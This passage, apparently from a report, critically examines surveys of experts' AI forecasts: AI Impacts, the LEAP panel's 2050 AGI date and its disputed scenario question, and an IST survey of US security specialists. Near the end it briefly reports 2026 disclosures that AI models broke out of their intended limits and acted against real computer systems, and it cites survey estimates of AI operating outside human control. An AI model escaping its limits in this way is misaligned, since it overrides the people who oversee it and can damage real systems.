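Katja Grace doubts that the effect would carry over to AI researchers, whose median estimate for extinction or a similar outcome was 5 percent in most versions of the question. Someone who meant a ten-thousandth of a percent and wanted a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers also gave 10 percent or more, which is hard to explain as a clumsy attempt to give a tiny number. To Grace's knowledge, the effect has appeared only once. Grace adds that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. This last argument is weaker, because people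 who are already worried about AI are more likely to have thought about it a lot.

A 50 percent date could not shift by anything like a factor of a million. The early end of a timeline could shift more, because the forecasts there are small probabilities. The 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2027 might have been lower if respondents had first read about lightning, but no one has tried this with AI researchers.

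### Whether averaging helps

The date by which experts see a 50 percent chance of HLMI shifts by 17 years depending on whether they are asked for a year or a probability, a difference in format that should not matter. Grace and colleagues treat such effects as a reason to trust their own forecasts less. Adamczewski notes that a purist might go further and say experts have no stable opinion to report.

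Averaging the two formats, the usual reply to this problem, cancels part of the error only if the right answer lies between the two. Suppose that a forecaster who used all the evidence well would have put the 50 percent date for HLMI 25 years from 2023. Then the fixed-probabilities answer of 17 years is 8 years too early, the fixed-years answer of 34 is 9 years too late, and the combined answer of 24 is only 1 year too early. If that forecaster would have said 12 years, both formats are too late, by 5 and 22 years, and the combined answer is 12 years too late, which is worse than the fixed-probabilities answer alone.

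Averaging the answers to the year and probability questions is a reasonable hedge for people who don't know which format to trust. Grace and colleagues say in their 2024 preprint that they don't know, and that they gave the two formats equal weight. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports no clear guidance in the psychological literature.

The combined forecast is still informative. The two formats give forecasts that differ by a factor of two in the number of years, but both put retail sales first, then HLMI, then FAOL. The HLMI forecast also shortened between surveys, whichever 2023 format is used. Even the longer 2023 figure, 34 years, was below the combined 2022 figure of 37 years. The 2023 HLMI result is better described as "between 2040 and 2057, depending on how the question is asked" than as 2047.

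Researchers can use the narrower tasks to compare the formats by scoring each half of the sample separately as the forecasts come due. But if AI advances faster than almost everyone expected, the format that produces earlier dates will score better even if it doesn't improve people's judgment.

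## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: a 2050 date for AGI and a disputed scenario question

Most respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey had not answered the previous one, so when the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, the results couldn't show how many individual researchers had changed their minds. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people about once a month. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well experts and the public predict events, launched it in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years.

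Two of LEAP's questions directly concern when AI will outperform people. One, from spring 2026, produced a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The other, from summer 2025, was about how far AI will have come by 2030, and the institute at first misdescribed what the answers meant.

### Who answers

For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) sought the people policymakers would be most likely to consult about AI. They drew up lists in four fields. The computer scientists were highly cited or had written top-rated conference papers, and the economists were leading figures in the discipline or specialists in AI and technology. The industry list covered contributors to the most advanced models and employees of heavily funded AI companies, and the policy list covered research staff at institutions such as Brookings and RAND. They also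 invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, and others whom invitees recommended.

In the first three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 119 in policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in industry and 68 in economics. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also took part. Murphy and colleagues weight the four expert fields equally, so economists and policy researchers account for half the weight in any "expert" figure. AI Impacts surveyed only people who had published at AI venues, so a difference between the two surveys' results may simply reflect who answered.

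Of the 4,013 people on the lists, 280 (7 percent) completed a survey. The other 59 experts presumably came from the *TIME* lists and the recommendations. Those who took part differed from those invited in two ways that might matter. Some 28 percent had ties to effective altruism, a social movement with a strong interest in the risks of AI, compared with 14 percent of those invited. Only 8 percent worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18 percent of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers, which brought the two shares to 12 and 16 percent, and found that their main results hardly changed. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the weights roughly double the influence of the laboratory employees on the panel, which makes the results more representative only if those employees think like the colleagues who declined.

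The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys and adds prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations. Each survey has five or six forecasting questions, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on it, nearly three times as long as the 2023 AI Impacts survey took. Panelists see background figures and the rule the institute will use to judge each answer. For questions about quantities, they usually give three estimates, with a 25, 50 and 75 percent chance that the true value will be lower.

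Despite all this care, panelists in the third wave read a question about AI in school lessons in opposite ways, and Murphy and colleagues dropped it from their analysis.

Some LEAP questions resolved within months. Murphy and colleagues plan to identify the panelists who do best on those and then examine their long-run forecasts. Early evidence from elsewhere suggests that most forecasters have been too cautious. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that experts had expected too little progress and superforecasters even less.

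### A date with a condition attached

The eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a two-part question. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year they would expect this agreement, assuming it happens.

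AGI here means a commercially available AI system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can do at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks better than a professional at the 90th percentile by 2025 standards. Running the system may cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor. In accountancy, for example, it would have to do at least 90 percent of the desk work better than an accountant who outperforms 90 percent of the profession. If that accountant costs $100 an hour, the system could cost up to $500 for an hour's worth of the same work.

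LEAP's AGI is easier to reach than HLMI in several respects. It needs no robots, may fail at a tenth of the tasks in each job, and may cost five times as much as a person, whereas HLMI has to be cheaper than a person. It is harder to reach in other respects, because the system has to beat strong professionals and someone has to be selling it, so a model that a company kept for its own use would not count.

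On balance, LEAP's threshold looks lower, mainly because it leaves out physical work. Yet the panel's median expert gave 2050, later than the 2047 that AI Impacts found for HLMI two and a half years earlier. The gap may be larger, since LEAP's panelists supplied years, and the AI Impacts respondents who did the same put HLMI at 2040. The different mix of people and the requirement that a majority of the panel agree could each explain the later date, but the answers don't show which matters more.

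The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that the panel will agree before 2100. Assuming it does, the median forecast year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median year of 2047.

These years leave out the 20 percent of cases in which the panel never agrees, or agrees only after 2100. To get the overall chance by a given year, the conditional chance has to be multiplied by 0.8:

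| By the year | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40 percent, not 50. It reaches 50 percent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Drawing a straight line between the figures for 2050 and 2065 puts that point at about 2057. For superforecasters, the same multiplication gives 40 percent by 2047. A headline that "experts expect AGI by 2050" would put the panel's forecast about seven years too early.

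Even 40 percent and 2057 are approximations, because the product of two medians can differ from the median of each person's product. Suppose one panelist gives a 95 percent chance that the panel will agree before 2100 and, if it does, a 90 percent chance that it will do so by 2050. A second gives 80 and 20 percent, and a third gives 30 and 50 percent. The medians are 80 and 50 percent, which multiply to 40 percent. But the three panelists' overall chances of agreement by 2050 are about 86, 16 and 15 percent, with a median of 16 percent.

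The example is extreme because its panelists rank in a different order on each answer. If the order were the same, the same person would be the median both times, and multiplying the medians would give the exact result. People who think AGI is more likely probably also expect it sooner, so 40 percent and 2057 are unlikely to be far off. The institute could give an exact figure by multiplying each panelist's two answers before taking the median.

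### A vote about AGI, and a second definition

The 2050 date is a forecast of when a panel will vote that AGI exists. The vote gives the question a clear test, which the HLMI question lacks, but it could come years after the technology or, if the panel is easily impressed, before it. LEAP's panelists already disagree about what existing systems can do. A panelist answering in 2026 also had to imagine who would vote in 2050, since the institute has planned only a few years of surveys.

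In the published summary, a footnote to the first mention of AGI timelines gives a different test, the first year in which an AI product on the market outperforms the best people at nearly all non-physical work. This is a higher standard because the AI has to beat the best people, not just most professionals. The test also has no cost limit and doesn't require a panel vote or success in every occupation.

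The longer definition appears beside the results and is presumably the one panelists used. Anyone who relied on the footnote would wrongly report 2050 as the panel's date for AI better than the best humans. A system could meet LEAP's longer definition while a tenth of the people in every profession were still better at the work.

Short summaries of LEAP results have drawn criticism before. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment, the company through which the institute recruited its superforecasters, complained that a blog post on the fifth wave left out nuance in the full report. Good Judgment had a stake because the question was about when AI would beat its forecasters.

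### Slow, moderate or rapid by 2030

In the first wave, in the summer of 2025, panelists read descriptions of three futures for the end of 2030. The descriptions ran to about three pages and covered many kinds of work. These are some of the differences between them:

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely a new solution to a hard problem | Fast, incremental advances from automated laboratories with human assistants | Years of research take days, weeks or months |
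| Freelance software work | About half of 8-hour jobs | Almost all jobs of up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better |
| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels that publishers could release after normal editing | Novels of Pulitzer or Booker Prize quality |
| Self-driving cars | None can drive everywhere | They go anywhere a human driver can | They are also 99.9% safer than human drivers |
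| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with some help | Do this in any American home as well as most people | Do this in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

The instructions told panelists to consider capabilities, not adoption. An ability counted only if the AI could do the work about as reliably as a professional, at a cost no higher than the professional's pay for the same time.

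Panelists predicted "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as best matching the general level of AI progress. They did not estimate how likely each scenario was. In December 2030 the institute will put the choice to the panel and compare the actual shares with the predictions. On average, experts predicted 28 percent for slow progress and 23 percent for rapid, which leaves 49 percent for moderate.

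Murphy and colleagues presented these figures as probabilities in their November 2025 report. They wrote that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario. They used the figure to show that experts expected slower progress than the heads of AI companies, some of whom were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the figure in its launch announcement without saying that the rapid scenario only had to be the closest match.

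### What 23 percent could mean

Yarrow Bouchard, a critic of forecasts that AGI is near, noticed the discrepancy and raised it in updates to a November 2025 post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Bouchard pointed out that a predicted share of the panel is not the chance of a scenario, just as a forecast that a candidate will win 55 percent of the vote does not mean that the candidate has a 55 percent chance of winning.

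A pseudonymous writer, titotal, took up the point in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025). The post separates three things that a reader, or a panelist, might take the question to be asking:

- the chance that progress will be rapid
- the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice
- the share of the panel that will choose "rapid"

Murphy and colleagues asked for the share, described it in a footnote as a probability about the panel's choice, and reported it in the main text as the chance of the scenario itself. Even someone who reasons perfectly will usually give a different answer for each of these three quantities.

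Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. If progress is rapid, the panelist is 90 percent sure that the panel will choose "rapid." If it isn't, there is still a 20 percent chance that the panel will choose it by mistake. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 0.361

or about 36 percent. The chance of being wrongly called rapid applies to the 77 percent of cases in which progress is slower, so it adds more than the panel's misses take away. The effect doesn't require a panel that leans toward "rapid." If the panel were 10 percent likely to be wrong in either direction, the answer would be about 28 percent, still above 23.

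For the share, titotal imagines a panel of 57. The panelist expects 49 of them to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 if it is not. The average of these outcomes, weighted by their chances, is

0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 = 11.3 + 10.0 = 21.3

which is about 21 people, or 37 percent of the panel. (The post gives 20 people and 35 percent, which would be right if the lower figure were 11 instead of 13.)

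The same beliefs could lead a careful panelist to write 37 percent or 23 percent, depending on how the institute scores the answer. According to titotal, the score is the squared error, which counts large misses heavily and makes the weighted average, 21 people or 37 percent, the best answer. If the score were the plain distance between the prediction and the result, the best answer would be 13 people, or 23 percent, because 13 is the more likely of the two outcomes. A guess of 13 would be exactly right 77 percent of the time and off by 36 people the rest of the time, for an average miss of 8.3. A guess of 21 would be off by 8 or by 28, for an average miss of 12.6.

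The calculation also works in reverse, and this shows how little the published figure says about the chance of rapid progress. If a panelist expects a share *a* of the panel to choose "rapid" when progress is rapid and a share *b* when it is not, and predicts a share *s* overall, the implied chance of rapid progress is (*s* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*). For a predicted share of 23 percent, three sets of expectations give very different results:

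| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing it if not | Implied chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 23% | 0% |
| 86% | 10% | 17% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

The first row uses titotal's panel, with 49 and 13 people out of 57. The share is certain to equal the probability only if the panelist expects everyone on the future panel to agree and be right.

Few people would do this arithmetic partway through a survey, and many may have answered a simpler question than the one asked. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, wrote in the discussion of Bouchard's post that he had thought the question was about the chance that a scenario would win the most votes. If a practiced forecaster could make this mistake, others probably did too. The 23 percent is then a mixture of shares and probabilities in unknown proportions, so the two can't be separated afterward.

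### Whether the slow scenario was slow

Bouchard originally objected to the scenarios themselves. The slow one already has AI completing half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs, writing songs as good as a major label's, and controlling robots that load dishwashers. Bouchard called this "either nearly AGI or AGI outright" and put its chance by 2030 well below one in a thousand. Panelists who expected AI to stall had no scenario that described their view. Calling a future this advanced "slow" may also lead panelists to treat it as the minimum to expect and raise their other answers.

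Bouchard had some outside evidence on household robots. Forecasters on Metaculus, who tend to expect fast AI progress, gave a median date of mid-2032 for a reliable general household robot, which is after the slow scenario's deadline. An optimistic Morgan Stanley analyst thought a robot for household chores would take about another decade. The comparison isn't exact, because the slow scenario requires only a robot that can handle a few chores in some modern homes, with occasional help.

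The software part of the objection is weaker now. In May 2026, about four and a half years before the scenario's deadline, the evaluation group METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take people about three hours, with an 80 percent success rate. Completing half of all eight-hour software jobs by 2030 no longer looks extreme. The slow scenario seems to have combined a modest expectation for software with a demanding one for robots, and panelists had to weigh the two against each other.

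Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied to Bouchard that "best matching" covered futures outside the range, because if AI fell short of the slow scenario, slow would still be the closest of the three. Some panelists had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025. Murphy also said that the institute had tried adding a section on current capabilities to the question, but that longer questions tire people and make their answers worse.

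This answers the complaint about missing options well, but it doesn't address the possible upward pull. It also changes what the 23 percent means. If "rapid" only has to be the closest match, a panelist in 2030 could choose it even if AI had never written a prizewinning novel or fixed a sink. One panelist who expected rapid progress in most areas thought robotics would be closer to the moderate scenario. But the announcement illustrated the result with Pulitzer-worthy novels and new cures for cancer, as if the experts had given a probability for all of these happening.

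Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, argued that the answers showed little sign of distortion, since experts gave the slow scenario 28 percent and so evidently didn't regard it as a very high bar. Bouchard replied that the results of a single version can't reveal a wording effect, because either a high or a low figure could be used to dismiss the concern. The 69-year gap between "tasks" and "occupations" in the AI Impacts survey supports Bouchard, because nobody would have seen it if AI Impacts had asked only about tasks. Murphy said that LEAP includes tests of framing, but this scenario question had only one version.

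### The defense and the correction

The institute asked panelists to predict the panel's votes instead of giving their own views because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. That would make a direct forecast impossible to score, whereas votes can simply be counted. Ezra Karger, another of the report's authors, gave titotal a second reason, using the example of a stubborn panelist, Bob, who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Bob's own opinion tells the institute little, but he can still usefully predict what the other experts will say, and the institute can reward him for accuracy.

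These are good reasons to include a question about the panel, but they don't justify reading its answers as beliefs about AI. As titotal pointed out, one person may predict that half the panel will say "rapid" because they think rapid progress has a 50% chance, while another may predict the same because they think the panel's judgment is no better than chance. They would give the same answer despite disagreeing about both AI and the panel. To fix this, titotal proposed asking three questions: how likely each scenario is, how likely each is to be the panel's most common choice, and what share of the panel will agree if progress really is rapid. The first would give the experts' own opinion, and the institute could score the other two.

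Murphy agreed early in the exchange to restore the words about the best match, but maintained that the figures could still be presented as probabilities. By December 2, 2025, after further discussion with titotal, the institute had changed the report and the announcement. In the corrected sentence, the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the new wording in a summary of LEAP's findings, but copies of both documents with the original wording are still online.

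Karger thought the critics made too much of one question, since several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings. This is a fair defense of the report as a whole, and titotal accepted it. But readers who want to know whether experts expect transformative AI by 2030 are likely to look at this question first, because it is one of the few about AI progress in general rather than a particular benchmark or industry.

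The AGI answers from 2026 give another reason not to treat the scenario figure as a probability. In the first wave, the median expert predicted that 20 percent of the panel would say "rapid" in 2030. In the eighth wave, the median answers implied a 20 percent chance that the panel would recognize AGI by 2039. Taken literally, the rapid scenario is more demanding than AGI, since it includes robots that can do housework anywhere in the world. If both figures were probabilities, experts would have given the harder event the same chance of happening nine years earlier. The questions differ in other ways, including that a majority of the panel must recognize AGI. Still, it seems more likely that the 20 percent for 2030 meant something other than a one-in-five chance of the full scenario.

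In the eighth wave, the institute also asked panelists when they expected a rapid-progress scenario, a question closer to what most readers wanted to know.

### Nine months later

The eighth wave repeated a question from the first about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. The question uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician and writer Nate Silver proposed in his book *On the Edge*. The scale is roughly logarithmic, so each level represents a much larger impact than the one below. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards or social media. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 changes the fate of the planet, as the rise of humans did.

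Each panelist divides 100 percent among levels 5 to 10, and the institute works out the average level. Someone who puts 30 percent on level 7, 50 percent on level 8 and 20 percent on level 9 has an average of 7.9. Among people who answered both times, the averages rose:

| Group | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
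| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The average expert's change was equivalent to moving 20 percentage points from level 7 to level 8. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74 percent of respondents stayed within one level of their earlier average, while 15 percent rose by more than one level and 11 percent fell by more than one. Comparing two separate samples would have shown the average rise but not that some respondents moved the other way.

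The level that respondents considered most likely changed more clearly than the average. The share of experts who gave level 8 their highest probability rose from 38 to 53 percent. Among superforecasters, the level most often given the highest probability moved from 7 to 8. Among all experts, including those who answered only once, the probability that AI would reach at least level 8 by 2040 rose from 63 percent in the first wave to 70 percent in the eighth, and the probability of at least level 9 rose from 32 to 35 percent.

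The comparison between individuals covers 264 experts and superforecasters, about two-thirds the number who had completed at least one of the first three surveys (399). If people who lost interest in AI were more likely to drop out, the measured rise may be slightly larger than the rise across the whole panel. The institute will never score the answers, because it considers the scale too subjective. The rise also can't be converted into an earlier date for AGI, because panelists were judging AI's effect on society by a fixed year. They could raise that estimate because they expected more capable systems or faster adoption of existing ones.

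## Military capability: surveys of national security specialists

No published survey appears to have asked when AI will outperform human military planners, pilots or commanders. Researchers have instead asked security specialists what they hope for and fear from AI in war, when AI in general will match humans, and how close certain military technologies are to use.

When defense planners borrow dates from general surveys, they can introduce errors. *Exploring the Future Operating Environment 2035 50* (2024), a paper on defense between 2035 and 2050 from the US think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, uses the 2023 AI Impacts forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). It equates HLMI with "weak AGI", although HLMI covers every task, and gives the 50 percent date as 2040, "down thirteen years from 2060". AI Impacts published 2047, which is thirteen years before 2060. This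 may be a mix-up of two results, since 2040 was the date from the half of the sample that supplied years. The difference matters to planners because 2040 is five years into the paper's period and 2047 is three years from its end.

### Who answered in 2026

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), another US think tank, has come closest to surveying the people who would use military AI. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 111 people to more than 70 questions. IST sent 350 invitations through professional networks and participants' suggestions, and collected the answers between April 30 and July 15, 2026.

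All the respondents were based in the United States, and 87 percent worked or had worked for the US government. They included retired generals, diplomats and intelligence officials. Fifty-five percent named technology or technology policy as a main area of expertise. Only 35 percent named the category that covers defense, command and control, and weapons, so most of the answers about war come from people who specialize in other fields.

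About 32 percent of those invited took part, compared with 7 percent for LEAP. The higher rate is weak evidence that the sample is representative, because IST invited people it already knew or heard about from participants. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of sample probably includes too many people who see AI as an important policy issue. The foreword, by IST's chief executive and a retired Air Force general, describes the sample size as "designed to ensure our audience was not overly biased in either direction", but no sample size can ensure that. Inviting more people through the same contacts would give a more precise estimate of that group's views without correcting the bias in who was invited.

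The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey and was a partner in it, also hosts a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. This is no reason to dismiss the results, because IST developed the questions and its authors take sole responsibility for the analysis. But a sponsor with a known position can still affect which subjects a survey covers and who agrees to take part.

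Everyone saw the answers in the same order, which may have favored options near the top of each list. This is a bigger problem for the risk rankings than for the timelines, because respondents typed in their own years for the timelines. Sixteen people answered in an interview, where they may have felt some pressure to give respectable answers.

### AGI-like systems by 2032

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues defined "AGI-like" systems as future AI with "human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains", and "ASI-like" (artificial superintelligence) systems as AI that would *significantly* surpass humans in all domains. The definitions don't specify whether "human-level" means the level of a typical person or a leading specialist. They also include no limit on cost and no test for whether such a system exists.

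For each event, respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of it happening. The median 50 percent year for AGI-like systems was 2032. Some 63 percent of respondents gave 2032 or earlier, and 80 percent gave 2035 or earlier. These percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities of AGI by those years. The share for 2032 is above half because many people gave that same year. No more than half can have named an earlier year, so at least 13 percent must have named 2032 itself.

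The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* web page also gives 2040 as the median year for a 90 percent chance of AGI, eight years after the median year for a 50 percent chance. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the typical respondent who gave years put 30 years between the same two probabilities for HLMI. The security specialists expected AGI much sooner and were much surer of the date.

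For the step from AGI-like to ASI-like systems, the median year was 2038 and the median gap was five years. The medians are six years apart, but the median of individual gaps can differ from the gap between medians. Twenty respondents said the step would never happen, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't make clear whether the 2038 figure includes them. If not, the median for the whole group would be later.

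The same uncertainty affects the finding that 81 percent expected ASI-like systems within ten years of AGI. If all 111 people answered, the twenty who said "never" make up 18 percent. If the 81 percent is a share of everyone, then almost everyone who expected ASI-like systems at all expected them within a decade of AGI. If it is a share of only those who gave a date, then about 66 percent of the whole group expected them within that time.

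Two respondents gave their three years in exactly the reverse order, and another 17 gave them out of order in some other way. The research team reversed the first two sets of answers and kept only the 50 percent year from the other 17. These mistakes can't have made the median much too early. If all 111 people answered, about 70 named 2032 or an earlier year. Even if all 17 were among those 70, removing them would leave 53 of 94 people, or 56 percent, so the median would still be no later than 2032.

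To show the whole group's uncertainty, the team also turned each person's three years into a curve made of two half-bells that meet at the 50 percent year and can differ in width. For someone who answers 2028, 2032 and 2050, if each half holds half the probability, the early side has a standard deviation of about 3 years (4 divided by 1.28) and the late side about 14 years (18 divided by 1.28). The team then repeatedly picked a respondent at random and drew a year from that person's curve, redrawing any year before 2026. This in effect averages the curves, as AI Impacts does, but the two adjustable widths let each curve match all three answers.

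As with LEAP's scenario question, it is easy to confuse the share of respondents with the probability they gave. The median respondent gave a 33 percent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but the Institute for Security and Technology reports on its web page that 33 percent of respondents expected this to happen. In the full report, the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent. Together with the median, this means that between 25 and 50 percent of respondents thought loss of control more likely than not.

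Only 40 percent of respondents saw at least a 5 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million or more people by 2050, so they apparently didn't equate losing control with disaster.

### Why LEAP's date is 18 years later

LEAP's AGI question and the IST survey overlapped in time, and two of the IST report's four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP. Yet LEAP's experts gave a median of 2050, or about 2057 without the assumption that the panel will recognize AGI this century.

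Different definitions may explain the gap between the surveys. LEAP defines AGI as AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all desk work. IST left respondents to decide what "human-level" meant, and some may have had a lower standard in mind.

But the difference in ability accounts for at most about six of the 18 years between the forecasts. IST's respondents expected an ASI-like system, which significantly surpasses humans in all domains, in 2038, while LEAP's forecast for AGI was 2050. The ASI-like system would be at least as capable as LEAP's AGI, so if IST's respondents answered consistently, they would have put LEAP's level of ability between 2032 and 2038. The limit would be somewhat higher than six years if the 2038 median leaves out the people who said "never".

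LEAP requires that a majority of its panel recognize AGI and that the system be for sale. These conditions could easily add a few years, but they could explain the remaining 12 years only if the panel kept denying for more than a decade that systems well beyond human ability were AGI.

That leaves the respondents and the conditions in which they answered. LEAP invited people mostly from fixed lists in four fields, while IST relied on personal contacts. Of IST's respondents, 93 percent had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. People who expect AI to soon transform security have more reason to work on it and to take part in a survey about it.

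IST's respondents also had much less time per question than LEAP's experts. IST designed its survey to take 30 to 50 minutes, or well under a minute per question, while LEAP's experts typically spent seven to nine minutes on each. Nobody has tested whether more time would make the security specialists' dates later or earlier. The evidence is thin, but who answered seems likely to matter more than how the questions were worded.

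Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that their timelines are close to those of professional forecasters. They cite a model from the forecasting group AI Futures Project and a Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI. A comparison with LEAP's superforecasters, whose median was 2047, would have suggested that the timelines are far apart.

### What the specialists said about war

None of the warfare questions asked for a date. In one, respondents ranked their top three concerns about the military's use of AI. The highest-ranked concern, which 62 percent put in their top three, was that AI would speed up operational decisions beyond what human commanders can control. Fully autonomous weapons that kill without human authorization ranked second, and adversaries' AI eroding US technological superiority ranked third.

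The top concern depends on AI being faster than a human staff, not on it making better decisions. A system could recommend a strike within seconds and still be wrong more often than the officers it puts under time pressure.

The scoring also limits what the ranking can show. A first place counted for three points, a second place for two and a third place for one, and the team averaged the points across respondents. A concern that everyone ranked third would score 1, the same as a concern that a third of respondents ranked first and everyone else left out. The scores show how much priority a group gives to a concern, but do not measure how likely it is or when it might happen.

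Respondents saw the best military opportunities in cyber defense and network resilience (73 percent) and in intelligence analysis and threat prediction (61 percent). Only 2 percent saw no significant opportunity. In written answers on intelligence work, one person expected AI to combine sources into a single picture "far beyond the capabilities of humans", while another believed a human analyst would still have to check the results. They disagreed about superhuman performance, but the survey had no question about the year in which AI might reach it.

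In other written answers, about what would help or hinder the US military in using AI, respondents most often mentioned people, especially the shortage of staff who understand what AI can and can't do. Many said the military's data sits in separate systems that can't exchange it. Slow purchasing came up in about a quarter of the answers on obstacles, and a culture that avoids risk came up in others. One respondent thought the military with "the highest learning rate" would outperform the others even if its AI was slightly worse.

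If the respondents are right about these obstacles to adoption, AI could become better than a human staff at planning a campaign years before any military benefited. Two countries with equally good AI could also benefit from it at very different times.

Answers about what AI *should* do are a poor guide to what people think it can do. About 96 percent of respondents said humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. A person could believe this and still expect AI to identify a false missile warning more reliably than an officer, because their objection to AI making the decision may be about accountability or the consequences of a single mistake.

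### Cyber operations

The closest thing to a comparison with human specialists comes from an optional set of questions on cybersecurity. Forty-two people answered it, most of them cybersecurity experts. They judged what AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision, could already do in mid-2026:

- 95 percent said that agents could assist experts with analysis
- 92 percent said that agents could find software vulnerabilities on their own, faster than experts
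- 82 percent said that agents could match human experts on specific cyber tasks

If all 42 answered, the last figure represents about 34 people. Matching an expert on some tasks is a lower standard than beating the best experts. Finding vulnerabilities faster is closer to that higher standard, although a faster agent may still miss the most important flaws. Even so, most of these specialists thought AI had already reached expert level in part of a military field, six years before the whole sample's median date for human-level AI in all domains.

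IST stopped collecting answers on July 15, 2026, before a series of disclosures that might have raised the figures further. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recount that in July and August, several developers and testers disclosed that AI models had broken out of their intended limits and acted against real computer systems. OpenAI disclosed its case on July 21.

In the cybersecurity group, 57 percent also expected AI to favor attackers over defenders in the near term. Both sides will use AI, so this is a forecast of which side will gain more from it, not of whether machines will beat people. Attackers could gain more even if AI never outperformed a skilled human hacker, because it could allow less skilled people to launch many more attacks.

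### What "deployable by 2040" means

An earlier survey did tie its questions to specific years. In the fall of 2021, the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy at the University of Hamburg (IFSH) asked 30 experts from Western Europe and North America to score the readiness of twelve military technologies in the United States, Russia and China for 2021, 2030 and 2040 (Favaro, Renic and Kühn, 2022, *Negative Multiplicity*).

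The scores ran from 1 to 9 on a scale that engineers use to track how far a technology has developed. Levels 1 to 3 cover research, and levels 4 to 6 cover development, from a laboratory test to a demonstration in realistic conditions. The last three levels count as deployment:

| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 7 | A prototype demonstrated in an operational environment |
| 8 | A complete and qualified system |
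| 9 | A system proven in an operational environment |

Four of the twelve technologies were uses of AI: command and intelligence (such as early warning and suggested courses of action), weapons (such as finding and striking targets), cyber operations, and information warfare (such as making or detecting fake videos). Favaro and colleagues published the average readiness scores as charts, without exact values, but they report that AI for cyber operations already scored 7 to 9 in 2021. It was among the most deployable of the technologies the experts considered high-impact, along with anti-satellite weapons and AI for information warfare. The experts expected all four uses of AI to be deployable in all three countries by 2040.

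Each of these forecasts rests on fewer than 30 opinions, because the experts scored only the technologies they felt able to judge. They gave about 8,000 numerical answers in total, and a full set for one technology had 48. That is roughly 167 sets across twelve technologies, or about 14 experts per technology on average.

The year 2040 is also partly a product of the questionnaire. It was the last year offered, and Favaro and colleagues warn that it may have acted as an anchor. The scale also stops at 9, so experts who think a system will be finished in 2031 and experts who think it will take until 2039 can both give it a 9 for 2040. This may be why the experts disagreed less about the future than about the present for almost all the technologies. Their scores for AI in cyber operations didn't vary at all for 2030 and 2040, and such complete agreement is much easier to reach at the top of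 a scale than in the middle.

The scale does not compare systems with people. Software that searches satellite photographs for tanks could reach level 9 by being proven in operations, even if it missed more tanks than a trained analyst. An army might still use it because it is cheap and can work through the night. A program that beat every human commander in a laboratory wargame might be only at level 4, because nobody had tried it outside the laboratory. We therefore cannot infer from "deployable by 2040" whether AI will command better than people by then.

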